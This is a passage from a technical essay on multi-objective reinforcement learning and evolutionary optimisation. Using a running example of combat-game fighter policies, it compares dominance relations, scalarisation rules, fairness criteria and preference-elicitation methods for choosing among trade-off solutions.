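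The relation works as intended. On one two-objective test problem, the archive held 19 solutions at κ = 0 and 101 at κ = 0.5. Across 16 problems with 50 runs each, the algorithm using it had the best average rank of the six compared, although hypervolume differed by only about 1% between the best and the worst. Despite the word "cone" in its name, the relation offers little to a designer with a primary objective, though it might suit one who wants an even sample of the whole front.

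Researchers continue to propose new relations based on trade-offs, such as the one in *W-dominance* (Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska, 2021) for incorporating a designer's preferences.

### More than one style

Branke thinks the transformation behind guided dominance is difficult to extend beyond two objectives. The difficulty is that each added interval doubles the number of combinations of end points to check. Two styles, each with its own rate, give four combinations, and ten styles give 1,024.

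When winning comes first and every rate starts at 0, though, the studio can check the worst case directly. Let a_k be the highest rate for style k. Policy x is at least as good as y at all the allowed rates if

$$W_x - W_y \ \ge\ \sum_k a_k \,\max\big(0,\ s_k(y) - s_k(x)\big)$$

Policy x dominates policy y if it meets two conditions. Its lead in win rate must be at least as large as its total shortfall on the styles where it is worse, with each shortfall multiplied by that style's maximum weight. It must also be strictly better than y on at least one objective.

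Under EMOGI's rule, the brawler (win rate 0.90, aggression 0.90, defence 0.10) dominates the all-rounder (0.80, 0.95 and 0.90). If the highest rate for each style is 0.12, the all-rounder's advantages in aggression and defence are worth up to 0.006 + 0.096 = 0.102 in win rate. This is just more than the brawler's lead of 0.10, so the two are incomparable. If the highest rate is 0.10, those advantages are worth at most 0.085 and the brawler dominates.

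Alpha-domination uses only one score for each objective, so it works with any number of objectives and is slightly stricter. In the same example, it would compare win rate, win rate plus 0.12 times aggression, and win rate plus 0.12 times defence. The brawler is ahead on all three. No score includes both styles at full weight, so the brawler dominates at 0.12 too.

### Counting style in a quarter of comparisons

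Another way to weaken a secondary objective is to ignore it most of the time. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used such a rule to study why biological networks consist of modules, which are clusters of nodes with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the network. They suspected that modules arise as a by-product of pressure to use fewer connections.

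They evolved small neural networks to look at an eight-pixel artificial retina and decide whether both halves showed a certain kind of pattern. The primary objective was the share of the 256 possible images that a network judged correctly. The secondary objective was a low connection cost, based on the length of the connections. Because performance mattered more, they changed the dominance relation in NSGA-II. For each comparison of x with y, the rule takes a random number r between 0 and 1:

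- If r is above p, x dominates y if it performs better, whatever the costs.
- Otherwise, x dominates y under ordinary Pareto dominance on both objectives.

The experiment used a p of 0.25 and ran 50 trials, each with a population of 1,000 for 25,000 generations. The baseline was networks selected for performance alone.

| | Performance and cost | Performance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score | 0.42 | 0.18 |
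| Median share of images judged correctly | 100% | 98% |
| Networks with separate modules for left and right | 56% | 0% |
| Median generations to adapt to a changed task | 3 | 65 |

In the changed task, a pattern on either side was enough. Switching from that task to the original one took a median of 12 generations with connection cost as a second objective, compared with 222.5 without it. Replacing connection cost with random numbers did not produce this improvement, so having a second objective does not explain it on its own.

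This is good evidence that a secondary objective can help the primary one, but much weaker evidence for the modified dominance relation. Clune and colleagues report that their results hold for other values of p, including p = 1 when the task stays the same, and at p = 1 the rule is ordinary Pareto dominance. They also found perfectly performing networks at many levels of cost, so the objectives conflict little at the highest level of performance, and priority matters less there.

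The rule doesn't depend on how large a difference is, so setting p = 0.25 doesn't make cost worth a quarter as much as performance. The table compares pairs of fighters under three relations.

| Pair | Strict priority | p = 0.25 | Exchange rate from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A dominates | A dominates 75% of the time | incomparable |
| B and C | B dominates | B dominates 75% of the time | B dominates |
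| A and E | A dominates | A dominates 75% of the time | A dominates |

A lead of one win in a hundred counts as much as a lead of 95 in a hundred. B cannot dominate A at any p, so the studio's complaint about strict priority still applies.

The fraction p is also a poor guide to how strong the priority is, because its effect depends on the population size and on how often the algorithm draws a random number. If the algorithm draws a new number for every comparison, E reaches the first layer only if all five better fighters fail to dominate it. The chance of that is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Only A is better than B, so B has a 25% chance. In a population of 1,000, a policy with 500 better performers would almost never reach the first layer, even at p = 0.95. If the algorithm instead drew one number for the whole ranking, E would be in the first layer a quarter of the time.

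*Resolving Anomalies in the Behaviour of a Modularity Inducing Problem Domain* (2021) notes that Clune and colleagues used NSGA-II to avoid specifying a trade-off, and says this is fine for engineering but questionable as a model of natural selection. For an engineer with a primary objective, leaving the trade-off unspecified isn't obviously an advantage. The studio still has to choose p, and it can't work out the right value from how much it cares about distance.

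Branke describes an older rule, by Cvetkovic and Parmee, that has a similar weakness. Each objective has a weight, and x dominates y if the objectives on which x is at least as good have a total weight of at least τ. Branke finds this rule coarse and hard to control because it too ignores the size of differences. Suppose win rate has a weight of 0.7 and distance 0.3. If τ is between 0.3 and 0.7, distance makes no difference to any pair with unequal win rates. If τ is above 0.7, x has to be at least as good on both objectives, and no value of τ gives a rule between these two.

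### Where bounded rates go wrong

An exchange rate depends on the units of measurement, unlike Pareto dominance. If the arena is 20 metres long and the studio starts measuring distance in metres, a limit of 1 per metre equals a limit of 20 on the old scale. The relation then keeps A to E, so it has no effect.

Many evolutionary algorithms rescale each objective by its range in the current population, which makes it easy to change units by accident. Branke points out that this rescaling assumes the ranges are equally important. If the algorithm applies the limit after rescaling, the limit's meaning changes with the population. With A to E in the population, a rescaled limit of 1 allows a true rate of up to 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Once D and E are gone, the same limit allows only 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. The studio should apply its limits to the original scores and rescale afterwards.

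Concave parts of the front cause a different problem. If D is back in the concave part, at a distance of 0.80 instead of 0.85, and a runs from 0 to 3, then C dominates D because it scores higher at both ends of the interval. The relation keeps A, B and C, and it also keeps E, which has the highest score at a = 3. The studio therefore loses D, which wins 40% of its matches, but keeps E, which wins none.

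Removing D is correct if the studio's rate really never exceeds 3, since C is then better for the studio. The example is more worrying for limits set generously to be safe, because raising the limit brings back the extreme fighter before the compromise, D, which returns only when the limit exceeds 4. Above that limit, the relation keeps D even though no weighted sum ranks it first, because the relation compares policies in pairs and no single rival beats D at every rate. Branke notes the same advantage of pairwise comparison over maximising one weighted sum.

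The most serious limitation is that no cone can express a hard minimum. A studio that insists on a win rate of 0.75 prefers a fighter at (0.76, 0.60) to one at (0.74, 0.90). It might well prefer (0.94, 0.90) to (0.96, 0.60), since both fighters win often enough. But the second pair is the first with 0.20 added to both win rates, so a cone order must treat the two pairs alike. For this studio, distance is worth no wins below the minimum but may be worth almost any number of wins above it.

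Whether a bounded rate removes E therefore depends on which other fighters exist. When a ranges from 0 to 2, B and C both dominate E. If training had produced only A and E, the relation would keep E, because at a = 2, A scores 1.15 and E scores 2.00. A constraint would reject E in either case.

The studio can combine the two by keeping constraint domination but using a bounded exchange rate, instead of Pareto dominance, to compare policies that meet the minimum. This would set a floor and limit trades above it. With a minimum of 0.75 and *a* ranging from 0.02 to 1, only B remains in the first layer.

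### Bounded rates in reinforcement learning

None of the experiments described above trained a reinforcement learning agent. Ikeda and colleagues optimised mathematical functions, as did Batista and colleagues, and the retina networks learned to recognise patterns. Branke's survey covers evolutionary algorithms, and only two of the studies it discusses had explicitly shown that partial preferences save computing time.

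The method should nevertheless carry over more easily than thresholds do. The two scores are weighted sums, so the designer can apply them to the reward at each step. If a fighter earns r_W for winning and r_d for distance, the agent receives the pair

$$\big(r_W + a_{\min}\,r_d,\ \ r_W + a_{\max}\,r_d\big)$$

and its expected totals are exactly the two scores for the whole match. Any algorithm that learns a Pareto front, such as Pareto Q-learning, can then run unchanged on the new rewards. It would return the policies that remain under the bounded exchange rate, and it would probably have fewer vectors to store along the way.

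Early rewards mislead thresholded Q-learning but do no harm under a cone order. Reward that the agent has already earned adds the same amount to every option, which leaves their order unchanged. This property lets the agent safely discard options in the middle of a match, but it also rules out a hard minimum.

A studio that trains with ordinary weighted sums can also apply its limits by training only on the weights they allow. A rate of a corresponds to a weight of 1/(1 + a) on win rate, so rates from 0 to 1 correspond to weights from 0.5 to 1. The studio would need only six of eleven learners with weights spaced 0.1 apart, and none of the six would return C or E. A model such as PARM, which takes the user's weights as input, could also be trained only on weights from this range.

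This saves effort but brings back the weakness of weighted sums on concave fronts. Jin and Sendhoff (2002), whose evolutionary method Branke describes, move the weights back and forth within a restricted range and store every non-dominated solution they find. On a concave front, a small change in the weights requires a large jump between solutions. With the six fighters, the best policy switches straight from C to E as the rate passes 2.67. A learner that follows the weights gradually has no policy in between to aim for, so it keeps one like D only if it happens to pass through it and saves it.

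## Rules that pick a policy without asking the designer

Minimum win rates and bounded exchange rates still require the studio to supply a number. Other rules seem to need none, because they pick a policy from the shape of the front or by a general principle such as balance. On the six fighters, the rules below mostly pick B or C. C is the better choice only if a unit of distance is worth more than 1.4 units of win rate, so a studio that uses a rule to choose between them is still judging whether distance is worth that much, possibly without realizing it.

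### Closest to the ideal point

The ideal point combines the best value of each objective, usually taken from different policies. For A to E it is (0.95, 1.00), which is A's win rate with E's distance. No fighter reaches it, so the rule picks the one with the smallest worst shortfall:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_i\ w_i\,\frac{z_i - V_i^{\pi}}{z_i - n_i}$$

Here z_i and n_i are the best and worst values of objective i among the policies under comparison, and w_i is a weight. This is the Chebyshev function that ranked D first in the argument for keeping the whole front, but it now divides each shortfall by the objective's range so that units don't matter. If the weights are equal, we can omit them.

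| Policy | Worst shortfall among A to E | Worst shortfall among A to C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.58 | – |
| E | 1.00 | – |

With all five fighters present, the rule picks C. If the studio first deletes D and E, which it would never ship, the rule picks B, even though neither B nor C has changed. With E in the set, the best distance is 1.00, and B is further from it than C is. Without D and E, the best distance is C's 0.70, and B is close to it. The range of win rates also shrinks from 0.95 to 0.15, so C's loss of 0.15 in win rate now counts as the largest possible shortfall.

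The change in the ideal point causes this even without rescaling. Before the deletion, the worst raw shortfalls are 0.40 for B and 0.30 for C. Afterwards, they are 0.10 for B and 0.15 for C.

*Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, brought this function from evolutionary computing into reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each objective. For each action, it finds the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point on any objective, then takes the action for which that shortfall is smallest. The ideal point is the best value seen so far on each objective plus a small constant, so it moves during training. An agent that had found A, B and C would therefore switch from B to C on discovering E.

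They describe the policies at the ends of the front as the least interesting to the user, because each maximises one objective regardless of the others. But these policies determine the ideal point.

Van Moffaert and colleagues wanted to find many policies, and the Chebyshev method found more than weighted sums did. On Deep Sea Treasure, it found 8 of the 10 Pareto-optimal policies, while weighted sums found 2. On a three-objective task in which an underpowered car has to escape a valley, 64 weightings gave 38 non-dominated policies with the Chebyshev method and 25 with weighted sums. Even with one fixed weighting, the Chebyshev learner found 6 of the Deep Sea Treasure policies, while the weighted sum found 1. Van Moffaert and colleagues count this as an advantage because the result depends less on the weights. For a studio that wants the rule to pick one fighter, it is a drawback, because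 the weights no longer determine which one.

The studio can remove the influence of unwanted fighters by fixing the ideal point and the scale in advance. With an ideal point of (1, 1) and no rescaling, the weights determine the order of B and C, and deleting D and E never changes it.

| Weight on win rate | Fighter picked |
|---|---|
| below 0.13 | E |
| 0.13 to 0.33 | D |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | C |
| 0.67 to 0.94 | B |
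| above 0.94 | A |

Equal weights still express a preference, because they are one setting among many and every non-dominated fighter comes first under some setting. Qiu and colleagues proved in general that varying the function's weights reaches every Pareto-optimal policy, with or without randomisation, and they recommend the function for this reason. Unlike a weighted sum, it can also single out any point on a straight edge, such as D between C and E. This gives finer control to a designer who has a preference, but a designer without one still has to choose the weights.

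Their training algorithm also shows how much the rule depends on the extremes. The agent doesn't know the ideal point in advance, so while the algorithm trains the policy it will return, it also trains an auxiliary policy for each objective alone. In the combat game, one auxiliary policy would learn only to win and the other only to keep away. The studio would therefore train E to find out how far B is from the ideal point.

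Like a threshold, the rule can leave C tied with a fighter that C dominates, such as one at (0.76, 0.70). Qiu and colleagues analyse a smooth version of the function, in which every objective affects the score. If all weights are above zero, this version returns only Pareto-optimal policies.

### The bend in the front

Many designers look for a knee, a place where the front bends sharply and moving either way gives up a lot of one objective for a small gain in the other. B is the obvious candidate. Moving from B to A gains 0.01 of win rate but loses 0.50 of distance, and moving from B to C gains 0.10 of distance but loses 0.14 of win rate. B therefore has the highest weighted sum at every exchange rate between 0.02 and 1.4, a seventyfold range, so a designer who knows little about the right rate has a good chance of being happy with it.

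Turning this idea into a rule requires a definition, and there are several. One draws a straight line between the two ends of the front and picks the policy furthest beyond it. For A to E, that means maximising

$$\frac{W}{0.95} + \frac{d}{0.90}$$

where W is win rate, d is distance, and the divisors are the two ranges. The rule is thus a weighted sum in disguise. Its exchange rate is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which is below 1.4, so it picks B.

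Changing the units of either objective doesn't affect this choice, because the range changes with them. But the exchange rate depends on the ends of the front, which the studio may not care about. If the studio deletes A for having almost no style, the front runs from B to E, the rate rises to 0.94/0.40 = 2.35, and the knee moves to C.

The knee can also be a policy the studio doesn't want. If training produced a fighter at (0.55, 0.99), this rule would rank it above B even though it loses 45% of its matches, because at a rate of 1.06 its extra distance makes up for the losses.

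Another definition of the knee uses the expected-utility metric, with all weights on win rate equally likely, and picks the policy whose removal lowers average utility the most. On the original scale, removing B lowers it by 0.026, removing E by 0.020 and removing C by 0.002, so B is the knee.

This definition depends on units. If the studio measures distance in metres in the 20-metre arena, an even spread of weights makes most of the imagined designers strongly favour distance. Removing E then causes them a loss of 1.32, and removing B a loss of only 0.004, so the definition picks E, the fighter that never wins. Rescaling each objective by its range makes B the pick again, but the result then depends on the ends of the front again.

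A third definition measures the angle of the bend between a policy and its two neighbours. The front turns by 53° at B and 15° at C. With distance in metres, these angles become 3.9° and 3.6°. B still has the sharper bend, but a designer looking at a plot in metres would see an almost straight line and might conclude that the front had no knee. Some fronts do have no knee. Between C and E, every step gives up the same win rate per unit of distance, so no point on that edge stands out.

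### Balance between the objectives

Instead of looking at the front's shape, a designer can look for even results. Lorenz dominance comes from the economics of income inequality. It sorts a policy's values from lowest to highest and replaces them with running totals:

$$L(\mathbf{v}) = \big(v_{(1)},\ v_{(1)}+v_{(2)},\ \dots,\ v_{(1)}+\dots+v_{(m)}\big)$$

where v₍₁₎ is the lowest value and v₍ₘ₎ the highest. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its running totals Pareto-dominate the other's. With two objectives, this means comparing the lower value and the total.

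| Policy | Lower value | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| B | 0.60 | 1.54 |
| C | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| D | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| E | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| F | 0.65 | 1.40 |

B has the highest total and C the highest lower value, and together they dominate the rest. The rule keeps B and C.

Lorenz dominance rests on the Pigou–Dalton principle that moving some of a total from the better-off to the worse-off is an improvement if it leaves a smaller gap between them. For example, (5, 3) is better than (8, 0). This is plausible for income. For policy B, however, moving 0.10 from win rate to distance gives (0.84, 0.70), which has the same total and a higher minimum, so Lorenz dominance ranks it above B. A studio that values a unit of distance less than a unit of win rate would consider this change a loss.

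When a fighter's win rate is higher than its distance, as with A, B, C and F, Lorenz dominance treats distance as the worse-off objective and gives a unit of distance at least as much weight as a unit of win rate. This is nearly the opposite of putting winning first. If training produced a fighter at (0.62, 0.95), the rule would discard B in favour of it, even though the new fighter loses more than a third of its matches.

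The rule also depends on units. When the other objective is measured in metres, win rate is the lower number for every fighter, so winning becomes the worse-off objective and Lorenz dominance keeps A to E.

### Fair transport lines

Lorenz dominance is much better suited to objectives that represent people. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues used it to plan public transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam (*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, 2026). They divided each city into grid cells and grouped the cells by average house price. The agent extends a line one cell at a time and earns a separate reward for each group, based on the share of that group's travel demand the line satisfies. Each group is one objective, and the experiments used 2 to 10 groups.

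Lorenz Conditioned Networks (LCN) adapts Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), a method that trains one network to produce many policies. The network receives the current state and a target vector return, and learns by imitating stored episodes that achieved similar returns. PCN gives priority to storing episodes close to the current Pareto front, while LCN gives priority to those close to the Lorenz front, which is usually much smaller.

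All methods trained for at most 30,000 steps, with five runs each. One metric was Sen welfare, the total reward multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1. The table gives normalised results for Xi'an.

| Objectives | Sen welfare, PCN | Sen welfare, LCN | Hypervolume, PCN | Hypervolume, LCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
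| 10 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

LCN's advantage in Sen welfare is expected because the measure rewards the equality that LCN selects for. The hypervolume results are more surprising, since hypervolume does not reward fairness. Michailidis and colleagues attribute them to the size of the policy sets. PCN returned fewer than ten policies with up to three objectives but more than sixty with ten objectives, too many for the network to learn well. LCN returned fewer than ten policies throughout.

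If the benefit comes from having fewer policies to learn, a studio with no interest in fairness might also get it from a different strict relation, such as a bounded exchange rate. Michailidis and colleagues did not test that, and the short training may have increased the advantage of a small set of policies.

They also let the designer relax the rule with a parameter λ between 0 and 1, which compares a mixture of the running totals and the plain sorted values:

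$$\lambda\,\sigma(\mathbf{v}) + (1-\lambda)\,L(\mathbf{v})$$

where σ(**v**) is the sorted list. At λ = 0 this is Lorenz dominance, and raising λ never removes a policy. On the six fighters, λ = 1 keeps A, B, C and E. D goes because B has both a higher lower value and a higher upper value, but E stays because its distance of 1.00 is the highest single number in the table. From λ = 0.9 downwards, only B and C remain.

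Even full Lorenz dominance can keep a very uneven policy if its total is high enough. Michailidis and colleagues point out that neither (8, 0) nor (3, 4) dominates the other. One of their remedies takes the stored episode with the highest total, divides that total equally among the objectives, and uses the result as a target. For the fighters, B has the highest total, so the target is (0.77, 0.77). C is by far the closest fighter to it.

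### Fairness as a single score

The generalised Gini welfare function turns the same idea into one number. It gives the largest weight to the lowest value, the next largest to the second lowest, and so on:

$$\phi(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \omega_i\, v_{(i)}, \qquad \omega_1 > \omega_2 > \dots > \omega_m > 0$$

With a weight of 0.8 on the lower value and 0.2 on the higher, C scores 0.72 and B scores 0.67. B comes first only if the weight on the lower value is below about 0.58. The studio would again have to choose a number, and the threshold corresponds to the same exchange rate of about 1.4 (0.58/0.42).

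In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) trained agents to maximise the Gini function for many sets of weights at once. They started from Envelope, which trains one network for all weighted sums, and replaced the weighted sum with the Gini function. A second version adds the rewards earned so far to the state, and a third also randomises its actions.

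Their example shows why earlier rewards matter. An agent has already earned (10, 0) and can now earn either (0, 10) or (5, 5). With a weight of 0.8 on the smaller reward and 0.2 on the larger, the future rewards alone score 2 and 5, so (5, 5) looks fairer. But the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7. An agent that considers only future rewards therefore makes the wrong choice, as thresholded Q-learning did.

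They also argue that a policy with the best Gini score always exists among those that are best for some weighted sum. This holds only if the agent may randomise. If the only policies are three deterministic ones with returns (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), no weighted sum ranks (4, 4) first, yet it has the best Gini score at the same weights. Tossing a coin between the first two gives an average of (5, 5), which has an even better Gini score, although each run is still unfair, with one objective getting 10 and the other 0.

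The tests covered three tasks, with five runs of each method:

- managing populations of sea otters and the abalone they eat (two objectives)
- collecting gold, gems and stones on a small grid (three objectives)
- choosing which of seven products to advertise (seven objectives)

Siddique and colleagues report that their methods, which were trained for a high Gini score, had the highest Gini scores on all three tasks. In hypervolume, the basic version was slightly below Envelope on every task, while the version that remembers rewards and randomises was the highest on each. Its lead over the best rival was 3% with the otters, 39% on the grid and under 1% on advertising, where the lead was far smaller than the variation between runs.

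The otter experiments also used three settings of the user's weights, (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). Envelope produced uneven populations, while the fair methods kept the two species closer in size, which is right if both must survive. But the Gini function assigns weights by rank rather than by objective. The largest weight goes to whichever species is doing worse, so a user cannot use the weights to put otters first.

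Fairness requires that swapping two neighbourhoods' results not change how good a transport line is, but swapping a fighter's win rate and distance should change how good the fighter is if winning is the primary objective. Swapping B's two values gives (0.60, 0.94), which has the same Lorenz totals and Gini score as B but loses 40% of its matches.

A studio could still use these rules for its secondary objectives. In the EMOGI example, the brawler and the skirmisher both win 90% of their matches. The brawler scores 0.90 for aggression and 0.10 for defence, while the skirmisher scores 0.20 and 0.80. The totals are equal, but the skirmisher's scores are more balanced, so it Lorenz-dominates the brawler. This ranking makes sense if the studio cares equally about both styles and measures them on comparable scales.

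### Could any rule be neutral?

The dependence on units looks like the easiest fault to repair. Siddique and colleagues mention earlier work that maximises Nash welfare, which is the product of the objectives rather than their sum. B comes first with 0.94 × 0.60 = 0.564, just ahead of C with 0.560. Measuring distance in metres multiplies every fighter's product by 20, so the order stays the same.

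But the product depends on where zero is set. A keeps a distance of 0.10 without trying to keep away, so the studio might reasonably treat 0.10 as zero. B's product is then 0.94 × 0.50 = 0.470 and C's is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.480, so C comes first. The designer no longer has to choose a unit, but still has to decide what distance counts as zero.

The same problem affects any rule whose choice doesn't depend on the objectives' units, their zero points, or which objective is which. When B and C are the only options, we can rescale each objective so that the fighter that does better on it scores 1 and the other scores 0. B becomes (1, 0) and C becomes (0, 1). We can also swap the columns without affecting the rule's choice, since it doesn't matter which objective is which. But the swap turns B into C, so the rule can't select one over the other.

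The Chebyshev rule with rescaling and equal weights always produces a tie when there are only two non-dominated fighters to compare, because each has a worst shortfall of 1. To break the tie, a rule has to use units, a zero point, other policies or the identity of the objectives.

The studio is willing to use the last of these because it knows that winning comes first, but this isn't enough to select B. After the same rescaling, every incomparable pair becomes (1, 0) and (0, 1). A rule based only on which column is win rate must therefore always favour the higher win rate or always favour the greater distance. Always favouring the higher win rate is strict lexicographic order, which picks A. To get B, the studio has to say how much win rate 0.50 of distance is worth, and it can't work that out from the vector returns.

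## Learning the designer's preferences

A studio can probably choose between shipping A and B even if it can't say how many wins 0.50 of distance is worth. Preference elicitation means asking the studio to make such choices and working out a utility function from its answers. For the six fighters, two answers can settle the choice if the studio answers reliably and its preferences have the form that the method assumes.

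### Two questions

Assume that the studio's utility is linear:

$$u = W + a\,d$$

where W is win rate, d is distance and a is the exchange rate, which the studio doesn't know. If it prefers B to A, then 0.94 + 0.60a is greater than 0.95 + 0.10a, so a is above 0.02. If it also prefers B to C, then 0.94 + 0.60a is greater than 0.80 + 0.70a, so a is below 1.4. B has the highest utility at every rate between 0.02 and 1.4, so the studio can ship B without learning anything more about a. The result is an interval of exchange rates, as with bounded rates, but the studio never had to name a number.

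The order of the questions matters. If the studio first compares B and C and prefers B, a is between 0 and 1.4. Only A could still beat B, by at most 0.01, or one win in a hundred, so the studio could stop after one question. If it first compares A and B and prefers B, a could be anything above 0.02. If a is 3, for example, E beats B by 0.26.

In decision theory, a choice's maximum regret is the most it could fall short of the best choice. One way to choose the next question is to pick the one whose answer should reduce maximum regret the most. Starting with B and C also ensures that two questions are always enough. If the studio prefers C to B, it then only has to say whether it prefers C to E.

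Questions can also be about invented fighters. A studio that prefers (0.80, 0.70) to (0.90, 0.50) has a rate above 0.5, because it gives up 0.10 of win rate for 0.20 of distance. With suitable pairs, each answer can halve the interval, so ten answers would narrow a range of 0 to 3 to a width of about 0.003. Choosing among the six fighters doesn't require that much precision, and the studio can't watch an invented fighter play.

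### Unreliable answers

People make mistakes and change their minds, particularly when two options are almost equally good. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by treating each answer as random:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

The number β measures how reliable the answers are. For a studio with a rate of 0.5 and a β of 20, the utilities of A, B and C are 1.00, 1.24 and 1.15. The studio would choose B over A 99% of the time, but B over C only 86% of the time.

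A single answer then makes some rates more likely without ruling any out. Suppose all rates from 0 to 3 are equally likely at first, which gives a 47% chance that a is below 1.4. If the studio says it prefers B to C, the chance rises to 77%. A second answer of the same kind raises it to 90%, if the two answers are independent. A designer who hears the same question twice will probably repeat the first answer, so it is better to ask about a different pair that tests the same rate.

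The Bradley–Terry model relates utilities to answers but doesn't specify the form of the utility function, so a Gaussian process can replace the linear formula. It assumes only that policies with similar vector returns tend to have similar utilities, and it gives a margin of error for each estimate. However, it requires more questions. A linear model can use the studio's answer about B and C to predict the studio's opinion of E, but a Gaussian process gives a very uncertain estimate for E until the studio has compared a similar fighter with something else.

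When answers are unreliable, it is safer to ask the question that should most improve the final choice than the one whose answer is hardest to predict. Unpredictable answers can be informative. Under the assumptions above, the studio would choose B over A with a probability of 97% and B over C with a probability of 47%, so the algorithm learns more by asking about C. But if it has already established that the studio likes two fighters equally, the answer is random and adds no information. Even an answer that reveals a lot about a can be useless. For instance, learning whether a is 0.3 or 0.9 doesn't improve the choice, since B is best at both rates.

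### A minimum that a linear model can't fit

Suppose the studio insists on a win rate of at least 0.75 and, once that is met, wants as much distance as possible. It prefers C to B, which implies a trade-off rate above 1.4, and C to D, which implies a trade-off rate below 2.67. A linear model fits both answers and correctly picks C.

Training then produces a new fighter at (0.74, 0.90). The linear model ranks this fighter above C at every rate between 1.4 and 2.67, but the studio rejects it for winning too rarely. That answer implies a rate below 0.3, which contradicts the studio's earlier answers.

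A Bradley–Terry model treats the contradiction as noise. With a β of 20, the rate that best fits all three answers is about 0.25, so the model now picks B, even though the studio said it prefers C. A Gaussian process could fit the answers better, but it assumes smooth utilities, so it would need several comparisons on either side of 0.75 to locate the drop.

The simplest solution is to ask the studio whether there is a win rate below which it would never ship a fighter. The algorithm can then apply that rate as a constraint and use comparisons only for the fighters that meet it. Contradictory answers to the comparisons are a sign that the studio should be asked this question.

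### Before, during or after training

If the studio answers before training, the algorithm has to train only one policy. But the studio is then judging fighters that don't exist yet, and it may ask for a combination that no policy can achieve. If it changes its mind, it usually has to train again. If the studio answers after training, it can choose among trained fighters, but the algorithm has to train many that the studio doesn't want.

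In *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, Zeng (2025) presents a method that collects the user's preferences during training. The method trains a population of policies and shows the user the non-dominated ones after each round. The user picks a favourite, and the algorithm then searches only for policies better than that one. The user may also return to an older policy outside the current search region.

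This saves training time, but an early choice can steer the search the wrong way. Suppose the studio picks F in a round before B and C exist. The algorithm would then look for fighters with a win rate above 0.75 and a distance above 0.65. C is in that region, but B isn't, because B keeps 0.05 less distance than F. A studio that would have liked B best might never see it. Zeng reports a similar trade-off. The interactive method could converge faster than non-interactive ones when the user strongly preferred one objective, as a studio that puts winning first does, but it risked getting stuck in a local optimum.

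A more systematic way to search is to divide the front into regions. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) presents IPRO, an algorithm that does this with guarantees. IPRO sends its queries to a training algorithm rather than a person, but a person could join in.

For the combat game, IPRO would start by training the best policy for each objective alone, which gives A and E. Any other policy on the front must win more often than E and keep more distance than A, so the rest of the front lies in the rectangle with corners at (0, 0.10) and (0.95, 1.00). IPRO then uses the training algorithm to find a Pareto-optimal policy that beats the lower corner on both objectives. With the version of the Chebyshev function that Röpke and colleagues used for this step, the algorithm would return C.

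C splits the remaining space into two rectangles, one between A and C with an area of 0.09 and one between C and E with an area of 0.24. The larger one contains only fighters that win less often than C. The two-objective version of IPRO searches the largest rectangle first, so it would find D before B.

At each step, the upper corners of the rectangles limit how far any undiscovered Pareto-optimal policy can be from the nearest one already found. Measured on the objective where the two policies differ most, this distance is at most 0.90 after A and E, 0.30 after C and 0.15 after D. The algorithm stops when the limit falls below a tolerance the user chooses. With a tolerance of 0.05, it needs at most 36 queries for this game and at most 723,901 for a problem with five objectives that each range from 0 to 1.

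A studio could avoid much of this work by looking at C as soon as IPRO finds it, although the published algorithm has no step for this feedback. If the studio ruled out shipping any fighter that wins less often than C, the algorithm could delete the larger rectangle and find B next.

The guarantee also assumes that the training algorithm always finds the requested policy. Neural networks don't always do this, so IPRO includes a procedure for correcting earlier mistakes. Röpke and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks with five runs each. On Deep Sea Treasure, it found the complete front in every run with two of the three training algorithms. On a task with four objectives, the furthest policy it missed was 2.84 away on average with its best training algorithm, compared with 8.5 for the best competing method. On a mining task whose front suits weighted sums, the best competing methods were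 slightly closer than IPRO, at 0.42 compared with 0.54.

### Letting the designer answer "neither"

A designer who sees two fighters may not be able to say which is better. Preference-based reinforcement learning, which learns a reward function from people's comparisons of an agent's behaviour, usually discards such cases. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) use them as evidence that the objectives conflict. In their method, an expert watches two runs and can prefer either one, call them equally good or call them incomparable.

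They extend the Bradley–Terry model to predict all four answers. Let δ be the list of differences in utility between the two runs, one for each objective, and let δ̄ be their average. Each answer gets a score:

$$h_{\succ} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\prec} = -h_{\succ}, \qquad h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha, \qquad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \gamma\sqrt{\sum_i (\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2} + b$$

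The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score. "Incomparable" becomes more likely when the differences point in opposite directions, and γ sets how strongly the expert reacts to such a conflict.

Suppose a studio compares B with A, and its utilities are ten times the values in the table of fighters. The differences are −0.1 for winning and 5 for distance. With α = 0.5, b = 0 and γ = 1, the studio answers "incomparable" 73% of the time and "B" 23% of the time. With γ = 0.5 and the other parameters unchanged, it answers "B" 60% of the time.

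Drago and colleagues prove several results about what an algorithm can learn from these answers:

- With two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements makes the fitting problem convex, so the algorithm may settle on a solution that only looks best locally.
- If the algorithm does find the best fit, their bound on the error in predicting answers halves when the number of answers quadruples. Going from two objectives to five takes about 16 times as many answers for the same bound, other things equal.
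- If it finds only a local optimum, the bound has an extra term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data.
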